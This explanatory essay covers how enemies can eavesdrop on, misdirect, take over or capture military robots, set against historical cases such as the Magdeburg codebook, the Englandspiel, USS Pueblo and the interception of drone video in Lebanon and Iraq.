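# How military robots can be hacked, captured and used against their own army

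## What an enemy gains from a war robot

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that armed forces use in the air, on land or at sea. These robots range from the size of an insect to aircraft with a wider wingspan than a Boeing 737, and many carry no weapon. In *I, Spy Robot*, a chapter on robots in intelligence work, Lin and Ford point out that most military robots do surveillance and reconnaissance, and that one, the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, is meant to retrieve wounded soldiers. Armies want these machines for work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. A drone can stay in the air far longer than a pilot can stay awake, and it has no crew on board who could die in a crash.

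Military robots differ in how much a person decides. The simplest arrangement is remote control, in which a soldier steers by radio and watches through the robot's camera. In many newer machines, software steers while a person picks the destination and decides whether to shoot. Software can also propose the targets, leaving a person only to approve or veto them. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Lin and Ford expected humans to stay in control in most situations, either by directing the robot or by keeping a veto. The level of control can also change within a single day, as when a drone that a soldier flies by hand flies itself home after the radio link drops. These differences matter to an enemy because a remote-controlled robot depends on its radio link, while a robot that works alone has to carry its instructions with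 it.

### Three gains and four routes

A soldier who changes sides brings along battle plans and tactics, and may then fight for the new side, as the American general Benedict Arnold did for the British. The World Economic Forum's *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots* (2016) compares robots with such defectors, and raises the question of whether someone could reprogram or hack a military machine to change sides. The essay adds that tanks, aircraft and submarines changed the value of a defector, because an enemy's weapon designs had become valuable in themselves.

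An enemy can gain information from a war robot, control of it, and knowledge of its design. The information includes maps, orders and recorded video. Control lets the enemy move the robot, blind it or fire its weapon. Knowledge of the design includes how the robot works and where it is weak. These gains keep their value for different lengths of time. A patrol route may be worthless in a week, and control lasts only while the enemy can keep it, but knowledge of the design stays useful for as long as the army uses that type of robot.

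An enemy has four ways of getting at these things:

- **Listening in** means receiving the robot's radio traffic and reading it, without touching the machine. Insurgents in Iraq watched American drone video this way with a $26 program. Brookings' *Why Hollywood Security Is Better Than the Pentagon’s* stresses that they could not control the drones, and likens what they did to following the police on a radio scanner.
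- **Misdirection** means feeding the robot false signals or scenes, so that it goes or acts wrongly while still following its owner's orders. The usual method is spoofing, which is sending a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real, most often a false satellite-navigation signal. A plywood tank that fools a camera is misdirection too.
- **Takeover** means giving the robot commands that it obeys.
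- **Capture** means getting physical possession of it.

The list omits jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, because jamming only takes something away from the owner. The enemy gains nothing more unless the jammed robot comes down where someone can pick it up. An owner can also lose control by accident, without an enemy gaining it. Lin and Ford mention a Fire Scout, an uncrewed American helicopter, that strayed into restricted airspace over Washington in 2010 when a software fault left its operators without control for about half an hour. Reports of "hacked" drones often fail to distinguish such losses of control from enemy takeovers.

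Most of the protections rely on encryption and authentication. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, which protects against eavesdropping. Authentication checks that a command comes from a person or device entitled to give it, which protects against takeover. An army may have one without the other. Neither helps much against the plywood tank, because a camera image of it carries no proof of origin to check. Both also depend on keys, the secret numbers that let a device read encrypted messages or prove who sent them. An enemy who extracts a key from a captured robot may be able to read messages and send ones that pass as the owner's until the owner changes the key.

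### The therapist's notes

An army has to give its robots data that an enemy could use against it. A robot cannot guard a road, for example, without data on where the road runs and whose soldiers are on it. The army is in a similar position to a therapy patient, who has to tell the therapist things they would tell nobody else. The therapist usually has to write some of them down. A rival who steals the notes can use them, and the patient suffers most, despite having only confided in the therapist. Both kinds of theft described below have happened to real patients.

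In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam that the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied and leaked. President Nixon's White House set up a Special Investigations unit to stop such leaks. Howard Hunt, a retired CIA officer working for the White House, wrote to Charles Colson, a counselor to the president, and proposed collecting "overt, covert and derogatory information" on Ellsberg to "neutralize" him (Hunt, 1971, *Memorandum from Howard Hunt to Charles Colson, July 28, 1971*).

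Ellsberg's psychoanalyst in Los Angeles, Lewis Fielding, had refused to speak to the FBI on grounds of confidentiality. *United States of America v. John D. Ehrlichman* (1977), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the criminal case that followed, describes how the order came about. Hunt suggested a secret entry. David Young, who ran the unit with Egil Krogh, had read a psychological profile of Ellsberg that the CIA wrote at their request. He thought it superficial and recommended a "covert operation" to examine the analyst's files. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's assistant for domestic affairs, approved this in writing, provided that it was "not traceable back to the White House." Ehrlichman testified that he had meant an ordinary private investigation. The jury found otherwise and convicted him of conspiracy and perjury, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict.

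Others shared the responsibility. The Nixon Library's *The Fielding Break-In 50th Anniversary* names Krogh as the official who authorized the break-in; he pleaded guilty and served four and a half months. The CIA had supplied disguises and a concealed camera, though the Rockefeller Commission's *Involvement of the CIA in Improper Activities for the White House* concluded that the agency did not know of the burglary in advance. Time's *More Evidence* found nothing to show that Nixon knew beforehand, but reported that in April 1973 he privately called the burglary "fully justified by the circumstances".

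On 3 September 1971 three men recruited in Miami broke into Fielding's office, used a crowbar on the file cabinets, and scattered pills to make the break-in look like the work of a drug addict. Accounts of what they found conflict. The burglars reported failure, and according to the appeal ruling Ellsberg's records "eluded them". The Associated Press (1973) carried a statement from Ellsberg's spokesman that the doctor had found the files containing those records opened. In Smithsonian magazine's *The World’s Most Famous Filing Cabinet* (2012), Ellsberg said that the burglars did find his file and that it held a paper of his that alluded to classified information. Both of these statements come from Ellsberg's side, and the burglars had little reason to invent a failure when reporting to the people who had sent them, so the question probably has to stay open.

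Time's *Nixon's Nightmare* reported Hunt's testimony that the unit then thought about searching Fielding's house, decided this was too risky, and gathered FBI records that helped the CIA compile "a secondhand psychiatric profile". An opponent who cannot get the notes will try to build the same picture from scattered information, and armies face this too. The theft backfired when it came to light during Ellsberg's trial for the leak, and the judge cited government misconduct and dismissed all charges.

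The second theft, in Finland, did far more damage. In November 2018 an intruder copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy provider. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the database covered about 33,000 patients and that the breach became public only in 2020. According to IAPP's *Finland court sentences hacker to 6 years in prison* (2024), the intruder demanded 370,000 euros in Bitcoin from the company and later demanded 200 euros each from patients. Many refused, and their therapy notes appeared online. More than 24,000 people reported receiving demands. According to a lawyer for some 1,500 of the victims, cited by The Independent, at least a few killed themselves because of the leak.

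In April 2024 a district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who has always denied the attack. Dark Reading's *Hacker Sentenced After Years of Extorting Psychotherapy Patients* lists among his offences 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated blackmail, 20 of aggravated blackmail and 9,231 of spreading private information. These figures suggest that very few people paid and that most of the harm came from exposure or the fear of it. In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal raised his sentence from six years and three months to six years and eleven months. The sentence became final on 13 July 2026, when the Supreme Court refused leave to appeal, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). Kivimäki had been free since September 2025, and the police have issued a wanted notice; his lawyer believes he is abroad. Hård af Segerstad's *From GDPR Compliance Failure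 to Criminal Offence* reports that the same appeal court acquitted the company's former chief executive of a data protection offence in December 2025, in a decision that was then still open to appeal.

Two features of the Vastaamo case carry over to robots especially well. The intruder did not have to go from patient to patient, because one store held everybody's notes. A fleet of identical robots can have a similar weak point, a common flaw: one weakness shared by every robot of a type, so that whoever finds it can affect them all. And most patients spent about two years not knowing that a stranger had their records. An army that does not know it has lost a key will go on using it, and will go on confiding in it, so to speak, which is why a theft that nobody notices can do more harm than an obvious one. (The scattered pills in Fielding's office were an attempt at the same advantage.)

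The most important difference between a robot and stolen notes is that a robot can drive, fly and shoot. Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They’ll Get Hacked* quotes the strategist Peter W. Singer on how new this is. Archers and riflemen never had to worry that the enemy would make their shots turn round, but someone with access to a weapon's software can do something like it. Singer added that a human would question an order that made no sense, whereas a computer would carry it out. A 2007 accident, with no enemy at the controls, gives some idea of the harm a hijacked weapon could do. Lin and Ford recount that a South African robotic anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned, emptied its magazines, killed nine soldiers and wounded fourteen.

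An army can also recover from a leak more easily than a patient can, because it can replace a key or move a camp, but a patient can't change their childhood. The law gives the army much less help. A judge threw out the case against Ellsberg and a Finnish court sentenced Kivimäki, but taking the other side's equipment is an ordinary part of war, and no court will order an enemy to return a drone. Some uses of a captured robot may still be unlawful. Lin and Ford imagine an army that captures an enemy robot, reprograms it and sends it back to work in secret. They ask whether this differs from fighting in the enemy's uniform, which they class as perfidy, a forbidden kind of deceit.

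### What one patrol robot carries

Suppose an army uses a wheeled robot, about the size of a golf cart, to patrol the tracks around a supply base at night. It has a machine gun that fires only when an operator approves. It also carries five things an enemy would want.

| What it carries | What it is for | Who suffers if an enemy gets it | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Finding the way along the tracks and past the army's own mines | Sentries whose posts are on the map, and drivers who use the same tracks | Until the army moves the posts and changes the routes |
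| Home position | Driving back when radio contact drops | The operators and mechanics who work there | Until they move |
| Radio keys | Reading orders, checking who sent them, encrypting video | Everyone whose equipment uses the same keys | Until the army replaces the keys |
| Target list | Picking out the vehicles and people the army is looking for | Soldiers who were counting on surprise, and informers whose reports lie behind the entries | For informers, as long as the enemy can reach them |
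| Recognition model | Telling enemy vehicles from friendly and civilian ones | Every unit with robots that run the same model, and bystanders if it misjudges them | Until the army retrains the model and updates every robot |

The third column does not include the robot itself. Losing the robot costs money, but most of the people at risk are elsewhere, and some may never have heard of it. For example, an informer in a village has no say in whether a robot carrying a list of informers drives past enemy lines.

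The harm from losing a robot's keys depends on how the army assigned them. If every robot at the base uses the same key, an enemy who opens one robot may be able to listen to all of them and perhaps command them. If each robot has its own key and holds no others, most of the damage is limited to the captured robot. Armies learned a similar lesson from stolen codebooks.

The recognition model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from hand-written rules, so even the army that trained it cannot tell what the robot will mistake for what just by inspecting it. An enemy with a copy has time to study its mistakes away from the battlefield, and a mistake found in one copy is likely to be in all of them. Replacing the model also takes much longer than replacing a key.

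Each of the three gains can also lead to another. Listening in on the patrol robot might reveal only its video, and misdirection might only send it to the wrong field. But if the enemy can reach that field, it can capture the robot, and may then obtain its keys and use them to take over a second robot, whose gun is already inside the base's defences. Each of these steps can fail, and good design makes failure more likely. For the defender, the harm from losing one robot depends on what else it gives the enemy access to.

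The robot could be built to destroy itself before anyone can open it, but Lin and Ford are wary of this because the charge could go off at the wrong time and place, injure people and set off an international crisis. They have similar doubts about a robot that defends itself or runs away, because it might run down a child as it escapes. Erasing the patrol robot's memory is a less drastic option, but the erasure has to finish before the enemy gets to the storage, and the enemy still gets the design. The army can also limit what the robot carries by loading only the stretch of map needed that night and leaving informers off the list. It can only remove so much, because a robot with nothing worth stealing on board probably cannot do the patrol.

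## Spies, stolen codebooks and captured radios before robots

One answer to worries about captured and hijacked robots is that the problem is old. Armies and navies have always had to trust people and equipment with their secrets, and enemies have always targeted both. Four cases from the twentieth century are a reasonable test of that claim, because historians know fairly well what the enemy took, how they used it and how long the owner failed to notice.

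### The codebook in the captain's locker

Just after midnight on 26 August 1914, in the first month of the First World War, the German cruiser Magdeburg ran aground in fog off Odensholm, an island at the entrance to the Gulf of Finland. According to HistoryNet, the ship carried four copies of the German navy's main codebook. The crew burned one, kept two in case they needed to signal to rescuers, and apparently forgot the fourth in a locker in the captain's cabin. Then somebody lit the fuses of the demolition charges by mistake, leaving the men four and a half minutes to get off. A Russian officer later searched the wreck, broke open the locker and found the book.

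Russia told its British allies, and in a telegram of 6 September, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, the British naval attaché in Petrograd suggested sending a warship to collect copies. On 13 October a Russian officer delivered copy number 151 to Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy. The officer had carried it in a satchel with lead sewn in, so that it would sink if he had to throw it overboard.

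The book listed German words beside groups of letters, like a dictionary, so that *Oktober* became OAX. But when the British codebreakers (soon known as Room 40, after their office) looked up the groups in intercepted messages, they got gibberish, because the Germans were disguising the letters a second time. OAX might go out as JVM. Room 40 worked out this second layer by early November. The German navy changed it now and then, but this only delayed the codebreakers for a while, because the book stayed the same. Replacing the book meant printing hundreds of pages and getting them to every ship.

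In December 1914 Room 40 read a message showing that German battle cruisers were about to sail, and the Admiralty placed ships across their route home. The Germans shelled Scarborough and Hartlepool, killing more than 100 civilians, and escaped in bad weather. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40* counts the raid as a failure to detect the enemy. HistoryNet's more detailed account suggests that the British knew ships were coming but did not know where they were going or that the main German fleet was at sea behind them. A month later another decoded message let the British intercept a German force at the Dogger Bank and sink the cruiser Blücher. *In the Shadow of Ultra*, by Bird and Hines, cites research showing that from December 1914 until the end of the war Room 40 gave the British fleet a day's notice of every German sortie except one.

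The German navy knew at once that it had lost the ship but was slow to accept that it had also lost the code. According to Bird and Hines, it was unaware of the problem until early 1915, then tried half-measures, and issued new signal books only in the summer of 1917. German officers tended to credit British successes to direction-finding, locating a ship by taking bearings on its radio. The Admiralty encouraged this mistake by attributing decoded information to "directionals" even in signals to its own fleet commander. The historian David Kahn called the three-year delay "one of the greatest security failures in history".

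Keeping the secret constrained the British too. They feared that the Germans would guess their messages were being read if the British acted on every one, and after the Scarborough raid Churchill had to put up with public criticism that he could have answered. An enemy who is reading an owner's messages has good reason to let some targets go, so the owner can't conclude much from seeing no obvious harm.

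### Agents who kept transmitting

An enemy can use a captured radio operator to keep sending messages, whereas a codebook can only be read. In the Second World War the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that supported resistance movements, parachuted agents into the German-occupied Netherlands. Each radio operator had a security check, a small deliberate mistake to put in every message. An operator caught by the Germans could give them his code and send what they told him to, but leave out the check so that London would know he had been caught. A mark added or left out for this purpose is called a duress signal.

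TracesOfWar's *England game* describes the case of Huub Lauwers, whose check was a misspelling at the sixteenth letter or a multiple of it. The Germans arrested him in The Hague on 6 March 1942. He told them, falsely, that his check was to write "stip" or "step" for "stop". On 19 March he sent his first message under their direction and left out the real check, which his seventeen earlier messages had all contained. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, was then receiving SOE's messages, and it noticed and reported the omission. Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. Eight days later SOE dropped another agent, and a Dutch informer working for the Germans was waiting for him with the right password.

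This was the start of the Englandspiel, or England Game, which Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, ran together with the German security police. A second operator, Han Jordaan, also left out his security check after his arrest. London reminded him to use it, so the Germans learned that he had one, and he then had little choice but to reveal it. Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, draw on SOE files released that year and report that the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London by April 1943. Lauwers said after the war that he had also slipped fragments such as "cau" and "ght", and eventually the whole word "caught", into his transmissions, though nobody in London acted on any such warning.

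SOE's reasons for overlooking the missing checks were less foolish than they look in hindsight. Agents' transmitters were weak and many messages arrived garbled, so it was hard to tell whether an agent had left out a deliberate misspelling or the transmission had corrupted it. Staff investigated each missing check separately and never considered them together. They often decoded only the useful content of a message and skipped the letters that held the check. They judged messages mainly by their content, which Giskes made sure looked sound. Still, MI6 had broken off contact with one of its own captured operators, Willem van der Reyden, when he left out his check, so the method could work if the people receiving the messages took it seriously.

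SOE had other warnings. Leo Marks, its head of codes, later said that he had been suspicious of the Dutch messages because they contained no coding mistakes, which frightened agents make. He sent one operator a deliberately garbled message that he thought only a trained codebreaker could read, and received an answer. SOE's own post-mortem, which Lashmar and Staerck quote, found serious doubts as early as July 1942 and a failure "to test suspicions" once they had arisen.

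By their count, SOE sent 56 agents up to October 1943. The Germans met 43 of them on arrival, and only eight of the 56 survived. Other counts differ somewhat and put the dead at about fifty. Eleven British aircraft also went down. Two agents who escaped in August 1943 revealed the truth when they reached London, where the British locked them up in case they were working for the Germans. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of Giskes's memoir, gives the length of the deception as 20 months. The Spectator (1953) reported that a Dutch official inquiry had left a suspicion of treachery inside SOE. Most historians now attribute the losses to good German police work and incompetence in London, and the released files fit that explanation well.

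Britain did much the same to Germany during those years. MI5, the domestic security service, ran the Double-Cross System, in which German agents in Britain sent their controllers messages that the British had approved. Some of the agents had given themselves up, and others had been caught through their own mistakes. Wulf Schmidt parachuted into Cambridgeshire in September 1940, but a captured agent had already told the British when to expect him. Schmidt changed sides under the codename Tate, and Germany awarded him the Iron Cross. With each agent, MI5 gained a radio, codes and, most importantly, the trust of his German controllers. It used these first to catch more spies, and later to mislead the Germans about where the Allies would land before the invasions of Sicily and Normandy.

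German intelligence seems never to have understood during the war what had happened to its British network, partly because MI5 controlled practically all of it. A false report is much harder to spot when the reports that might contradict it come from the same source. SOE had been in a similar position in the Netherlands, where the Germans controlled the radios that sent messages confirming that the resistance was growing.

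### Pueblo, Walker and Kerckhoffs's principle

On 23 January 1968 North Korean forces seized USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship. Its crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher machines, according to the *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) by the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications. The men used sledgehammers and fire axes in a room too crowded to swing them properly. They knocked parts off circuit boards and left the pieces on the deck. By the time they reached the second of two KW-7s, machines that encrypted teletype messages, the North Koreans had boarded and nobody could find a hammer. One crewman thought that replacing a single part could make the machine work again. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites an NSA finding that the North Koreans captured up to 80 percent of the ship's 539 classified documents and pieces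 of equipment.

Yet NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) ultimately concluded that losing the machines posed zero "absolute threat" to future American messages on those systems. The report explains that designers had built all American cipher machines to withstand an enemy who knew how they worked.

Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". An army makes thousands of copies of a machine and uses them for years, so sooner or later it will lose one, but it can replace a key without rebuilding anything. By contrast, much of the German navy's security in 1914 depended on a thick codebook that was slow to replace.

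After the Pueblo's capture, the Americans followed the principle. On 24 January they ordered everyone who had the ship's current keys for the main machines to stop using them, and by 1 March they had replaced all the future keys that had been on board.

But the ship also carried old keys, for November and December 1967. Navy rules required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. Washington had posted a list authorising the destruction, but the post office had returned it as undeliverable, so the keys had stayed on board. Officials assumed the crew had followed the rules, so nobody reviewed the messages sent with those keys. They learned otherwise eleven months later, when North Korea released the crew. By then much of the old radio traffic no longer existed and nobody could assess the damage. The NSA doubted that North Korea had recorded the encrypted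 messages, but thought the Soviet Union might have. If so, it could have used the old keys to read them.

The final report also warned that knowing the machines would "greatly facilitate" the use of any keys that an enemy obtained secretly. The Soviet Union was already obtaining keys from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who had walked into its Washington embassy in late 1967 and offered to sell secrets. Station HYPO reports that he left a package of KW-7 keys at a hiding place in Virginia in early January 1968, shortly before the Pueblo's capture. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed services knew that the Soviets had the KW-7 but assumed that it was useless to them without the key lists. The services were right that the machine required the lists, but they did not know that the Soviets were getting them.

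As a custodian of cipher material, Walker had been responsible for the keys. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) says that he sold secrets for 18 years, made about $1 million and recruited a friend, a brother and his son. A common estimate is that his keys let the Soviets read more than a million messages. The Navy's checks did not catch him. His former wife, Barbara, told the FBI, which arrested him in May 1985. His Soviet handlers had warned him that she was the weak link, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014).

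How much the Pueblo added to this is uncertain. The NSA's 1969 reports describe the transfer of the captured material to Moscow as only a possibility. The Soviets had other sources on American cipher machines, including NSA defectors, equipment lost in Vietnam and an Army warrant officer, Joseph Helmich, who began selling details in 1963. Walker's keys would probably have been valuable to them even without the ship's machines and manuals, though these would have saved them time.

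The final report also shows a limit of Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle protects the messages, but the design itself may still be valuable to whoever captures it. The NSA expected its most serious long-term loss to come from other countries copying American methods, which would make their messages harder for the United States to read. The design of a lost robot may also be worth copying.

### Beacons that led aircraft astray

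The British also used a forerunner of today's satellite-navigation spoofing in the Second World War. Aircrews navigated at night by taking bearings on radio beacons at known positions. British stations picked up German beacon signals and rebroadcast them from other places, usually with more power. A German navigator who tuned in then took his bearing on the British transmitter, or on a mixture of the two signals. The British called this meaconing, from "masking beacon". In July 1941 a German bomber crew landed at an airfield near Bristol, apparently believing they had reached France.

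In the terms used for robots, the bomber was misdirected and then captured. Meaconing differs from spoofing in the strict sense because the signal is genuine but arrives from the wrong place or at the wrong time. Encryption alone does not stop it, because a repeated message is still correctly encrypted. The receiver must have some other way to detect the problem, such as a precise clock or a second means of navigation to compare with the first. A wartime crew had a compass, a map and sometimes a view of the ground, and could become suspicious when these disagreed with the radio.

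### The habits these losses taught

The best protection is to give each holder of secrets as few as possible. SOE's agents in the Netherlands knew too much about one another. After the Germans told one captured agent that someone had betrayed him, he revealed that several others would be meeting in a bar in Utrecht on 1 May 1942. A notebook the Germans found during the arrests there led them to Jordaan, who gave another agent's telephone number to a man he took for a friend. The Pueblo's commanders ordered the ship to leave unneeded cipher systems ashore, but it sailed with four machines for receiving fleet broadcasts and no keys to use them with. The NSA concluded in its damage assessment that the crew would probably have destroyed more of the important material if there had been less clutter aboard.

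Changing keys on a schedule limits how much any one theft can reveal, even if nobody notices it. This did not help against Walker, who could keep selling the new keys. Destroying old keys and papers matters just as much, and has to be routine, because people will do it badly in the last half hour with the enemy alongside. The crews of the Magdeburg and the Pueblo both tried hard and still left the enemy what it needed.

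Duress signals are the hardest of these habits to keep up. They depend on someone far away who is willing to believe bad news and to let one missing letter in a message stop an operation that seems to be going well. The organisation also has to avoid mentioning the signal in its ordinary messages, which SOE failed to do.

In these cases, the owners usually knew about the loss. Germany knew that the Magdeburg was gone, and the capture of the Pueblo was known worldwide. But the owners misjudged what had survived or whether the enemy could use it. An army that loses a drone behind enemy lines can make the same mistake, because it often does not know whether the drone was destroyed.

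The four cases are famous partly because the owners were so slow to respond, so they should not be treated as typical. The Americans cancelled the keys the day after the Pueblo was captured. Quick responses like this make much duller stories, but there must be many more of them.

### A turned agent and a turned robot

A captured person can resist, lie or warn. Lauwers lied about his check and tried to warn London, which paid no attention. Nathalie Sergueiew, a Double-Cross agent whom MI5 called Treasure, had a secret signal that would have told the Germans she was under British control. Angry with the British over her dog, she kept it from MI5 for months and revealed it only shortly before the Normandy landings. She could have wrecked a large part of the deception without MI5 knowing.

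But people can also change their minds, on their own or under pressure. Van der Reyden had warned MI6 by leaving out his own security check. Joseph Schreieder, the German police officer who worked with Giskes, claimed that Van der Reyden also gave away the code and security check of another operator, Aart Alblas, whom the Germans then tracked and arrested. A CIA file on Schreieder records this claim and includes a list noting that the Germans had promised Van der Reyden a pardon. Walker betrayed his side for money, without being captured or threatened.

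A robot cannot be bribed, frightened or talked round, which is an advantage over Walker. But it also has no loyalty to fall back on once an enemy has its keys. Engineers can build in substitutes for some of what Lauwers did, such as a sensor that erases the memory when someone opens the case, or a regular signal to headquarters that stops if someone tampers with the robot. Like a radio operator's security check, these safeguards can fail. An enemy with a second robot of the same type can take it apart and look for them, and somebody at headquarters still has to notice when the signal stops.

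Interrogation is also slow and unreliable compared with copying a computer's memory. The NSA estimated that questioning the Pueblo's technicians saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis, and it thought they could eventually have learned everything from the hardware and manuals anyway. Turning an agent takes constant work. Giskes had to write believable messages, keep his operators cooperating with promises that they would save lives, and fake the progress of a resistance army that did not exist. An enemy who can give a robot valid commands can move it without such deception, but may still need to deceive its owner about where it has gone.

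When an army replaces agents with robots, the risk of bribery shifts to the people who load the keys, write the software and repair the machines. John Walker sold US Navy cipher keys to the Soviet Union without capturing a cipher machine, and an insider today could likewise help an enemy hack a drone without touching it.

The risk to the secrets a robot carries is an old one. Before robots were involved, trusted holders lost secrets, owners failed to notice, and enemies used them against the side they came from. These cases are a weaker precedent for what a captured robot can do. A stolen codebook can't sink ships by itself. The British still had to send a fleet to the Dogger Bank, and the Englandspiel lasted only as long as people in London kept deciding to send aircraft. Each decision gave somebody a chance to become suspicious. An enemy who takes over an armed robot may be able to fire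 it without first fooling anyone on the owner's side. The scale may also be different if one flaw runs through a whole fleet of robots, whereas Giskes had to catch his agents one or two at a time.

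## Drones overheard and lost, 1997 to 2011

For years the first large drone fleets, those of Israel and the United States, sent their video to the ground unencrypted, so anyone in range with suitable equipment could watch it. Both armies knew this but assumed that their enemies could not pick up the signal or would not understand the pictures.

### The ambush at Ansariya

On the night of 4 September 1997, sixteen men from Shayetet 13, Israel's naval commando unit, landed on the Lebanese coast north of Tyre to plant two bombs near the town of Ansariya. At 12:41 a.m., as the main group was about to cross a road, explosions knocked the men down, and a firefight began with fighters from Hezbollah and Amal, two Lebanese armed movements. Eleven commandos died, including their commander, Yossi Korakin, as did a doctor from the rescue force.

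Thirteen years later Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said on television that Hezbollah had intercepted video from an Israeli drone and worked out from it that Israel was planning something in the area. "Our men waited there for a few weeks," he added, according to Ynetnews' *Nasrallah describes 1997 ambush*. He had reasons to exaggerate. In the same speech he accused Israel of murdering the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri, and *Hezbollah Claims it Hacked Israeli Drone Video Feeds* (2010) notes that his evidence included intercepted drone pictures.

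In Ynetnews' *What really went wrong in botched 1997 Shayetet 13 operation?*, Yoav Galant, a former commander of the unit, explains how the drone video could have given the raid away. On earlier missions, drone crews had filmed many places to hide their target, so a viewer could not tell which one mattered. This time the drones flew along the coast, stopped at a possible landing place and scanned the route inland, back and forth, zooming in on points such as the gate where the bombs later went off. Somebody who knew the countryside could have worked out the plan from the video alone. Israel had two encrypted drone systems, but they sent only black-and-white pictures, and the army reserved them for special operations and did not class this raid as one.

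Israel held four inquiries, which disagreed about how much Hezbollah had known:

| Led by | Did Hezbollah plan the ambush in advance? | Role of the drone video | What the army did with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabi Ofir, 1997 | No, the commandos met it by chance | A possible leak, but unproven | Kept it as the official version until 2010 |
| Gadi Zohar, about 1998 | Considerable likelihood that it did | Even part of the video would have exposed the raid | The chief of staff rejected it |
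| Giora Zorea, 1999 | Two of three members thought Hezbollah was only guessing that troops might come | The third member, an Air Force officer, thought it had probably leaked | Followed the majority |
| Kobi Agmon, 2010 | Yes, though without knowing the exact night | Hezbollah intercepted it live and planned from it | Senior commanders accepted it |

Military intelligence at first blamed the commandos' own bombs. Ofir and Zohar both rejected this because the dead men's bodies contained metal balls and X-rays of the Israeli bombs showed none. Ofir's view that the ambush was bad luck lasted much longer. It was plausible because Israeli troops had raided deep inside Lebanon a month earlier, and Hezbollah had responded by setting more ambushes away from the front. But when the findings came out, JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that some of the bereaved families didn't believe the ambush was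 bad luck.

Agmon's team, unlike the others, had Nasrallah's own film. They compared it with the army's archive and found that one clip came from a drone flight on 31 August 1997, a few days before the raid. The original recording lasted half an hour and showed the landing place, the route and the spot where the bombs went off. This is strong evidence that Hezbollah had the video. The team also considered whether an agent had supplied it, or whether Syria or Iran had intercepted it and passed it on, but concluded that Hezbollah had probably intercepted it directly as the drone transmitted it. It is a reasonable guess that Hezbollah also recorded the thirteen earlier flights over the route.

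Other failures contributed. About two hours before the landing, an Israeli aircraft spotted a vehicle parked on the planned route, but soldiers at headquarters marked it in the wrong place and nobody told Korakin. Israeli intelligence also noticed that Hezbollah had gone silent on the radio, but attributed the silence to a bombing in Jerusalem that day. Korakin changed his route by several hundred metres on the way, which might have saved his men, but every possible route crossed the same road.

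Twenty years after the raid, the army said there was a "high probability the ambush was planned in advance". Ynetnews describes this as the first official admission, but Fyler's *Shayetet victims' families demand justice* had already written of one in 2010. It is also unclear how quickly Israel fixed the flaw. Nasrallah said Israel encrypted all its drone video after the ambush, but in late 2010 The Jerusalem Post reported that the army "planned to only use encrypted drones in future operations".

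### American video on Iraqi laptops

In late 2008, American troops in Iraq detained a Shiite militant and found video recorded from Predator armed drones on his laptop. The following July they found more on other laptops, which a person familiar with the matter described as "days and days and hours and hours of proof" in *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009). The militants had used SkyGrabber, a $26 Russian program that picks up what other people download by satellite. One of its developers said he had no idea it could receive drone video. People in Baghdad mostly used it to watch European football without paying, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*.

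The title of that article is accurate because the militants only received a broadcast. HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* adds that the military knew of at least one similar case in Afghanistan.

There had been warnings since the 1990s. During the Balkan wars, private satellite dishes picked up drone video, and people in Bosnia joked that the Disney Channel was harder to get. CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* lists later warnings, including a 1999 presentation at an Air Force school and a British satellite hobbyist who came across NATO video from Kosovo in 2002. The most serious was in a 2005 CIA report. Before the American invasion of 2003, Saddam Hussein's minister of industry had seen live overhead video supposedly showing American bases in Turkey, Kuwait and Qatar. According to the report, a relative of Saddam's with a computer science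 degree had probably found an unencrypted drone feed.

In 2004, some officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff feared that Russia or China would alter drone video before it reached American commanders, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. A commander might see an empty field on the screen while a tank brigade was crossing it. Such tampering would misdirect people rather than the drone, and authenticating the video protects against it. The officers' superiors were preoccupied with roadside bombs and largely dismissed the idea. The reports from Iraq describe only people watching the video, not tampering with it.

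### Why the commands were safer than the pictures

The Pentagon encrypted the commands that flew the drones but not the video they sent back. In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security writer Bruce Schneier attributes the difference to who needed the keys. Pilots sat at desks on American bases, where a few people with security clearances could guard keys, change them and destroy the old ones. The video went to soldiers of several nationalities, on many kinds of receiver, in places that changed from day to day. If a key arrived late or an ally was not allowed to have it, troops under fire might have no picture. Michael Wynne, Air Force secretary from 2005 to 2008, similarly said that the military wanted to share the video as widely as possible, especially with coalition partners, and that sending it unencrypted was the easiest way.

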